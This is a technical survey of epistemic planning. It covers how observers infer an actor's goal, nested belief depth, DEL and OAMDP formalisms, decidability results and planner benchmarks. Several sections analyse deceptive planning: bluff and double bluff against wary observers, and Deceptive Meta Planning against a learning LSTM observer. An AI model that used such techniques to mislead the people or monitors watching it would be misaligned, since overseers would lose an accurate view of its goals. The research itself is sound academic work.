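Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) can express beliefs about plans directly. For example, the formula B*o* [west] atA means that the observer believes the actor will be at A after going west. Shvo and colleagues leave this approach to future work. The thesis *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans* uses a DEL-based framework to represent teammates' nested beliefs about plans, so that teammates can correct misunderstandings that threaten the plan while communicating no more than necessary.

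### Recognising a goal, then correcting a belief

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022) combines recognition and correction in a system for Pepper, a semi-humanoid robot. In its kitchen example, Alice puts a bowl in one cabinet and leaves, and Bob moves it to another. When Alice returns and takes out a can of soup, the recogniser infers that she wants to make soup and will look for the bowl where she left it. Pepper then uses the validity formula to plan a correction and tells her where the bowl is.

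Here too, the system needed an extra constraint. Without it, Pepper could tell Alice that the bowl is no longer in the first cabinet and then move it out of the second. They would no longer disagree about any of the plans under consideration, but Alice still wouldn't know where to find the bowl. The planning goal therefore also requires at least one plan that Pepper believes will work and that Pepper believes Alice expects to work.

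This second stage treats the inferred goal as fixed. If the recogniser returns the wrong goal, Pepper will correct beliefs about a plan that Alice doesn't have. The system nevertheless runs the recogniser with a satisficing planner to save time, and uses optimal planning only for the later steps.

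## How nesting depth enters each formalism

Two kinds of nesting matter when an actor plans for an observer. The modal depth of a formula is the number of modal operators nested inside one another. An agent's reasoning level is the number of nested models of other agents it uses, where the innermost model describes an agent that ignores everyone else. An actor that ignores its observer is at level 0. An observer who expects such an actor is at level 1, an actor that plans for this observer is at level 2, and an observer who expects that kind of planning is at level 3.

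An observer's level and the modal depth of its beliefs can differ greatly. After a misleading turn east in the corridor event model, the observer believes that gB is common belief, so it holds beliefs of every modal depth, such as B*o* B*a* B*o* gB. But it is still a level-1 observer, because it makes the keyhole assumption.

### Counting operators

If we count a goal operator G toward nesting depth, as we do a belief operator, the depth of a belief about a goal depends on how the modeller represents the goal. In the table, the atom gS represents Alice's wish to bring the cake to the party without Eve knowing.

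| Statement | With a goal atom | With a goal operator |
|---|---|---|
| The observer believes that the actor's goal is A | B*o* gA, depth 1 | B*o* G*a* atA, depth 2 |
| The actor believes that the observer believes this | B*a* B*o* gA, depth 2 | B*a* B*o* G*a* atA, depth 3 |
| The observer believes that Alice wants a surprise | B*o* gS, depth 1 | B*o* G*Alice* (cake ∧ ¬B*Eve* cake), depth 3 |
| Alice believes that the observer believes this | B*Alice* B*o* gS, depth 2 | B*Alice* B*o* G*Alice* (cake ∧ ¬B*Eve* cake), depth 4 |

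The atom reduces the nesting depth by two in Alice's case, but it does not refer to Eve, so the modeller has to encode the wish for secrecy in the preconditions.

The planner's own point of view can add another operator. In the corridor example, the goal B*o* gB describes the situation from outside, as if the planner knew which world is actual. A planner that is one of the agents can only ensure that it believes its goal has come true, which gives B*a* B*o* gB. Bolander and Andersen avoid writing this extra operator by marking every world the planning agent considers possible as a candidate for the actual one, and counting a formula as true if it holds in all of them. In such a model, φ and K*a* φ are true in the same cases. Shvo and colleagues also omit the observer's operator, because their whole problem description represents the observer's beliefs. The observer's belief about what Alice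 believes about Eve has depth three when written in full, but depth two in their notation. Depths from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat the planner's own operator the same way.

### Every depth at once, or one assumed observer

A finite epistemic model fixes beliefs of every depth, because we can follow its arrows for as many steps as we like. This can commit a modeller to more than they intended. The initial corridor model uses two worlds to represent an observer who doesn't know the goal. But in this model the actor also knows that the observer doesn't know, the observer knows that the actor knows this, and so on. To represent an actor who is unsure what the observer knows, the modeller has to add worlds.

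An OAMDP's belief function allows only one observer belief after each history, so the actor is always certain what the observer thinks. The model cannot represent what the observer thinks the actor expects the observer to conclude.

Miura and Zilberstein derive this simple model from a much richer one, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent cannot see the state directly and keeps a probability for each possible state. In an interactive POMDP, it keeps probabilities for combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent. This model specifies what the other agent can observe, what it has observed so far and how it chooses its actions. The model may be a simple mechanism, such as a finite-state controller, or another interactive POMDP that contains a model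 of the first agent. This nesting has a finite depth.

Five assumptions turn the interactive POMDP into an OAMDP:

1. The observer is passive, so its only available action is to do nothing.
2. The actor knows what the observer can perceive and how the observer reasons.
3. The observer sees every state and every action of the actor.
4. The actor sees every state.
5. The reward depends on the observer only through the observer's assumed belief.

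Under these assumptions, the observer's history is the same as the actor's. Miura and Zilberstein show by induction that, at each step, one combination of physical state and observer model has probability 1. The actor therefore doesn't need probabilities for different observer models, which is why an OAMDP has none.

The first assumption rules out observers who respond, so the model can't represent whether a legible plan would help anybody. In a full multi-agent model, an actor can decide that disclosure isn't worth the effort because the other agent would do the same thing anyway. Miura and Zilberstein's self-driving car example shows the limitation. The car's goal is for a pedestrian to see that it has detected them, and the most legible policy is to start braking at once and continue until the car stops. But the simulated pedestrian moves one step forward with a probability of 0.9, whatever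 the car does. Miura and Zilberstein admit that this isn't strictly true of pedestrians, but defend it as reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian and not the other way round.

The second assumption removes doubt about which observer the actor faces. The third and fourth exclude hidden movements and hidden states, though the later PO-OAMDP lets the observer miss parts of the route.

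In return, planning becomes easier. With a Bayesian observer, the OAMDP is PSPACE-complete, whereas Miura and Zilberstein cite a doubly exponential complexity for interactive POMDPs with finitely nested models.

### Why deception undermines the keyhole assumption

Most methods for inferring goals, including those of Baker and colleagues and of Ramírez and Geffner, make the keyhole assumption. Miura and Zilberstein warn that it fails once the observer knows of an attempt at manipulation. In their example, an actor with possible goals X and Y can go towards Y to mislead the observer, but an observer who knows about the trick might infer X.

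The keyhole assumption is accurate when the actor ignores the observer, but it is false when the actor plans around the observer's inferences, because the actor's moves no longer have the probabilities the observer uses. For example, if the actor always enters the other goal's corridor, the naive observer with β = 1 gives the true goal a probability of 0.12 every time.

More generally, a Bayesian observer who knows how likely each move is for each goal cannot be systematically wrong. A single move may lower the probability this observer assigns to the true goal, but moves never lower it on average over the actor's moves and the possible goals, weighted by their prior probabilities. Systematic deception therefore requires an observer with a wrong model of the actor.

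Concealment does not need a further level of nesting, because the middle corridor works for both goals even if the observer knows the policy. Disclosure can benefit from an observer who knows what the actor is trying to do. If the observer assigns probability 0.1 to the actor being a helpful one that always enters its own goal's corridor, the observer's belief that the goal is A after a turn west is 0.91 instead of 0.88.

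### A wary observer

Suppose instead that the observer gives a probability ρ to a deceiver that always enters the other goal's corridor. With probability 1 − ρ, the actor follows the usual softmax policy with β = 1. Both destinations are equally likely for either kind of actor. After a turn east,

P(gA | east) = (ρ + 0.035(1 − ρ)) / (ρ + 0.295(1 − ρ))

The numerator combines deceivers bound for A, who always go east, with ordinary actors bound for A, who go east 3.5 per cent of the time. The denominator adds the 25.9 per cent of ordinary actors bound for B who go east. A becomes the more probable goal when ρ + 0.035(1 − ρ) exceeds 0.259(1 − ρ), that is, when ρ is above 0.183.

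| ρ | Belief in A after east | Belief in A after west |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.183 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Such a small suspicion is enough because ordinary actors usually take the middle corridor. A turn to either side therefore raises the probability of a deceiver from 0.10 to 0.27. At β = 3, where the observer expects ordinary actors to be very efficient, the critical value of ρ is 0.045. Without any suspicion, that observer would be 99.8 per cent sure of B, but a 5 per cent chance of a deceiver makes it favour A.

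The observer's suspicion also makes it harder for honest actors to signal their goal. At ρ = 0.10, a turn west raises the observer's belief in A by only 0.14, compared with 0.38 for a trusting observer, so the reward weight needed to justify the detour rises from 2.63 to about 7.2.

In DEL, we can make the observer wary by adding a deceptive event, which requires gA for the move east and gB for the move west. If the observer considers both this event and the ordinary presumed one possible, they learn nothing about the goal from either turn, as in the earlier event model without the keyhole assumption. Every corridor then satisfies the strong concealing formula, and no plan achieves B*o* gA or B*o* gB at the entrance.

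The value of ρ does not affect this result, because an arrow is either present or absent. The modeller can still choose among three observers. After a turn east, the first considers only the ordinary event and believes B, the second considers both events and remains undecided, and the third considers only the deceptive event and believes A. If belief means a probability of at least 0.75, these observers correspond to values of ρ below 0.049, between 0.049 and 0.426, and above 0.426, respectively. A plausibility ordering allows a fourth observer, who also believes B after the turn but can revise that belief.

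Shvo and colleagues mention another remedy, Masters and Sardina's measure of how far an actor departs from optimal behaviour. An observer could use it to lower its confidence in its predictions. After a turn east, the observer would then be less sure of B but would have no particular reason to favour A.

### Bluff and double bluff

An actor bound for A can mislead a wary observer by going west, just as an honest actor would. At ρ = 0.30, the observer then gives B a probability of 0.64, and the trip has a cost of 4, compared with 6 for going east. An observer who expects this double bluff will again read a turn west as a sign of A.

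| Observer's level | What it expects of an actor bound for A | How it reads a turn east | Cheapest corridor for misleading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary behaviour, with west likelier than east | B | East, cost 6 |
| 3 | East, to mislead a level-1 observer | A | West, cost 4 |
| 5 | West, to mislead a level-3 observer | B | East, cost 6 |

The readings keep alternating as we add levels. More reasoning doesn't always help the actor. If the actor prepares for a level-3 observer but meets a level-1 observer, it goes west and reveals its goal.

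An OAMDP stops the regress in the belief function. Miura and Zilberstein point out that this function may include recursive reasoning, and the wary observer needs only four types, one for each combination of goal and honesty. The designer chooses the observer's level in advance, and the actor always reasons one level higher. An interactive POMDP also stops at a fixed depth, but below that depth the actor can be unsure which observer it faces. For example, the actor may want to mislead an observer who is either naive or wary with ρ = 0.30. Going east gives the higher expected belief in B if the probability that the observer is wary is below 0.73, and going west does if it is above. At 0.73, all three corridors give 0.5.

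In DEL, the regress stops in the preconditions. The deceptive event requires only gA, and nothing in the model explains why an A-bound deceiver goes east. To include the reason, we could add an atom n for "the observer takes moves at face value" and change the precondition to gA ∧ B*a* n, so that the deceiver goes east only if it believes the observer is naive. This precondition has modal depth 1. A double bluff might depend on what the actor believes about the observer's beliefs, which requires depth 2.

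Hypergame theory, a branch of game theory in which each player may perceive a different game, has its own hierarchy. In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) illustrate it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors is an option. In a first-level hypergame, neither player suspects that the other sees a different game. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player suspects this, and a third level adds beliefs about such suspicions. The theory allows any number of levels, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three, partly to keep computation manageable and partly because studies have found that people's strategic reasoning seldom goes further. In the 49 studies they reviewed, practical systems often simplified or flattened the hierarchy.

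The extra distance of a detour can also stop the regress. Even the shorter detour, west, adds one unit of travel and can improve the belief by at most one half if the observer treats the two goals symmetrically. An actor that values a complete change of belief at less than two units of travel therefore takes the middle corridor, no matter how many levels the observer reasons through.

Even an actor that cares more has a stable outcome. Suppose it takes the middle corridor for both goals, and the observer would remain undecided after any turn. Neither the actor nor the observer can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The actor hides its goal at the lowest cost but cannot mislead the observer.

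### What depth costs an epistemic planner

The plan existence problem is to determine whether any sequence of the available actions achieves the goal. Bolander and Andersen showed that this is decidable for a single agent but only semi-decidable for several. With several agents, a breadth-first search will eventually find a plan if one exists but may run forever otherwise, and no general method can always determine whether a plan exists.

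Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable. The table shows how decidability depends on the modal depth of the conditions attached to events. A postcondition has a modal depth when an action's effect on a fact depends on somebody's beliefs.

| Preconditions | Postconditions | Plan existence with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | None | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
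| Depth 0 | Depth 0 | Decidable |
| Depth 1 | None | Undecidable |
| Depth 1 | Depth 0 | Undecidable |
| Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Undecidable |

The problem in the third row was still open in Bolander's 2023 slides. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves it undecidable by a reduction from Post's Correspondence Problem. In that problem, each tile in a given set has one string of zeros and ones on top and another below, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repetitions allowed, spells the same string on top as below. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles.

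In the proof, a plan has two stages. Actions in the first stage add tiles by lengthening two chains of worlds in the epistemic model, one for the top string and one for the bottom string. Actions in the second stage remove the last symbol from both chains if the symbols match. The plan succeeds only if it removes every symbol. A planner that could always determine whether such a plan exists could therefore solve Post's correspondence problem. The actions never change a fact, and their preconditions depend only on worlds at most one step away along the arrows.

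Epistemic planning is undecidable with two or more agents, whichever of the usual conditions their accessibility relations satisfy. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) lists the problem as undecidable for the multi-agent versions of the standard logics, including K45 and S5. With one agent, the problem is decidable if the agent knows what it does not know, as in S5 and KD45.

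The original corridor moves are in the second row because they have propositional preconditions and change only the actor's location. Adding the precondition gA ∧ B*a* n, which explains why a deceiver goes east, would move them to the fourth row. This makes no practical difference with three corridors and one choice, since a planner can try everything. But a general planner for actors who reason about their observers' naivety is not guaranteed to return an answer.

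Even in the decidable cases, the depth of the goal affects the complexity bound. For actions with propositional conditions, Bolander gives an upper bound of (n+1)-EXPTIME for a goal of depth n. The bound is doubly exponential for B*o* gA, which has depth 1. Replacing the atom gA with a goal operator would add another exponential if we treat G like one more agent's belief operator.

### Planning with a bounded depth

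Another way to limit computation is to limit how deeply the planner reasons. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (2024) provides a basis for this with a method for shrinking an epistemic model while preserving all formulas up to a chosen depth. If p is true in every world of a long chain, an agent that reasons no deeper than the chain's length cannot distinguish the chain from a single world with a loop. The new method replaces the chain with that single world, whereas the older method of merging worlds leaves the chain unchanged because its worlds lie at different distances from the end.

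*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) uses such contractions in a planner with a depth bound b. After each action, the planner replaces the resulting model with the smallest one that satisfies the same formulas up to that depth. If the contraction has lost information, any later action with conditions of depth c reduces the reliable depth by c, because the planner needs that much depth to evaluate them. The planner abandons a branch when the remaining depth is too small to check the goal. If it finds no plan, it increases b and starts again.

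Any plan it returns is also a solution in the full model. And if there is a solution with at most u actions, the planner will find one with the bound

b = cu + o

where c is the greatest depth of any precondition or postcondition and o is the depth of the goal. In the original corridor model, c is 0 and the goal B*o* gB has depth 1, so a bound of 1 is enough for a plan of any length. With depth-1 preconditions and a ten-step plan, this formula gives a bound of 11. A smaller bound may be enough in a particular case, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

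The proof also shows why each extra level is expensive. With *a* agents and *p* atoms, there are at most 2^p distinguishable states at depth 0. At each further depth h, the limit is

N(h) = 2^(p + a·N(h − 1))

For two agents and two atoms, this gives 4 states at depth 0, 1,024 at depth 1 and 2^2050 at depth 2. The worst-case running time is therefore (b+1)-fold exponential. The problem becomes tractable if there are fixed limits on all of the following: the number of agents, the number of atoms, the depth of the conditions, the depth of the goal and the plan length. Bolander and colleagues note that limiting only some of these is not enough.

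The depth-bounded planner was consistently faster than an ordinary breadth-first search on standard problems. Another test used a custom domain in which one agent has to turn on several switches, each under the supervision of a different colleague. The other colleagues don't notice, so the full epistemic model grows with every switch. The goal concerns only the switches, and the depth-bounded planner can reduce every state to a single world. With eight switches, it took 16 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for the ordinary search. With nine, it took 3 minutes, while the ordinary search exceeded its 30-minute limit.

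A second-order belief goal benefits less, because the planner must keep at least that goal's depth. A low bound may also rule out a short plan that relies on higher-order reasoning and leave only a longer one. Bolander and colleagues had not yet measured this trade-off.

### Why one planner slowed down and another did not

The tests by Shvo and colleagues show that the time added by deeper nesting also depends on how a planner stores beliefs. The table gives the average time in seconds for a recognition run with seven candidate goals when the observer has seen 10 per cent of the actions.

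| Problems | Depth of belief | RP-MEP | MEPK | EFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 1 | 1.72 | 0.12 | 1.49 |
| | 3 | 549.24 | 0.31 | 1.49 |
| Selective Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 1 | 67.12 | 0.36 | 324.89 |
| | 3 | 912.54 | 9.54 | 324.89 |

RP-MEP translates the problem into classical planning, which has no belief operators, so every nested belief that might matter becomes a separate true-or-false variable. The number of these variables grows exponentially with depth. With three agents, there are 3 possible belief operators and 27 possible sequences of three, before counting negations.

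EFP works with epistemic models directly. A model already contains beliefs of every depth, so a deeper goal only requires the planner to follow more arrows when it checks the formula. The problem is that the models grow. In the small Grapevine problems, EFP's time rose from 1.49 seconds when the observer had seen 10 per cent of the actions to 58.12 seconds when the observer had seen all of them.

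The published EFP times for depths one and three are identical to the hundredth of a second in every row. Separate timings are unlikely to match so exactly, so the same measurements may appear twice. However, Shvo and colleagues say that depth did not affect EFP and that this is consistent with earlier results by EFP's developers.

A planner can also limit depth by leaving out deeper beliefs. Shvo and colleagues warn that if the limit is two, the observer can represent what John believes Alice believes, but not what John believes Alice believes about Bob's beliefs. The observer may then fail to recognise a goal like Alice's surprise.

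Better search guidance can reduce the number of models a planner has to examine. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained graph neural networks to estimate how many actions separate an epistemic state from the nearest goal state. These networks suit the task because an epistemic model is a graph of worlds and labelled arrows. To produce training examples, the program searched smaller problems, worked backwards from every goal state it found, and recorded the distances.

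On 66 unseen problems from the training domains, the guided search examined 64 states on average, compared with 242 for breadth-first search. These averages cover the middle half of the problems that both methods solved. But the guided search solved 59 problems, while breadth-first search solved 61, and it took 1.00 seconds compared with 0.92 because each estimate takes time. Briglia and colleagues expect to reduce this overhead by evaluating many states together.

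The estimates helped least in a domain where the problems differed only in how deeply their belief formulas were nested. The two searches examined similar numbers of states there, 10 and 14. Briglia and colleagues attribute this to a weak training signal.

### An observer that learns

An observer can also become wary through experience. Suppose an observer with ρ = 0.05 sees the same actor go east and later learns that it arrived at A. A deceiver would certainly have gone east, while an ordinary A-bound actor would have done so only 3.5 per cent of the time. The observer's probability that the actor is a deceiver therefore rises to 0.60. If the actor goes east again on its next trip, the observer gives A a probability of 0.86, so going east no longer deceives it.

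In DEL, an atom for "this actor is a deceiver" would have a similar effect. If ordinary actors never go east on their way to A, seeing an actor go east and then reach A removes every world in which that actor is ordinary. The observer then takes the actor's next turn east as a sign that the actor is heading to A.

An observer with no concept of deception learns more slowly. If it counts which destination followed each corridor, and gives its initial expectation the weight of ten earlier trips, its counts for the east corridor start at 8.8 for B and 1.2 for A. It then needs eight deceptive trips before it considers A more likely than B.

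*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tests an observer that learns associations of this kind without reasoning about the actor's intentions. The observer is a two-layer LSTM network that receives a sequence of map positions and returns a probability for each of five candidate goals. The researchers first trained it on shortest paths, so it began with the expectations of a naive observer. In each of 400 episodes, it made a prediction from the first 40 to 60 per cent of the actor's path, then received the whole path and the true goal and updated its network. The actor received the observer's prediction and could adjust its policy. The maps had 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 cells, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times.

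The comparison included five actors. One always took an honest path, and two used existing methods for deceptive path planning. The fourth, the "naive" agent, added the observer's latest prediction to its reward and updated its policy after every episode. The fifth used the new method, Deceptive Meta Planning. It made the same kind of update after each episode, but every two episodes it also changed the policy from which the next updates started.

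The existing methods deceived the observer well at first. But one of them kept to largely the same route, and the observer soon learned which goal that route led to. The naive agent adapted too late, because by the time it responded to the observer, the observer had already changed. With Deceptive Meta Planning, the observer gave the true goal the lowest probability throughout the 400 episodes, though the agent's paths were slightly longer. Its routes also became more varied over time, while the naive agent's stayed close together.

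In a second experiment, pirates pursued the actor by heading for whichever goal the observer considered most probable. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of actor and observer, using versions of each from after 50, 200 and 400 episodes. The pirates caught every kind of actor more often as the observer gained experience. The actor with the new method was caught least often at each stage, and its capture rate rose most slowly.

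The paper attributes the advantage to anticipation. Its proof adds a term to the update that represents how the actor's path will change the observer's next predictions. But the algorithm's formula omits this term, and the program uses a simplified version of that formula. The greater variety of routes may therefore explain the result just as well.

The actor also received the observer's exact probabilities after every trip, which a real deceiver might not have. The observer made only one small update per episode, based on the most recent path. An observer that remembered all earlier trips, or considered that the actor might be adapting to it, could be harder to deceive.
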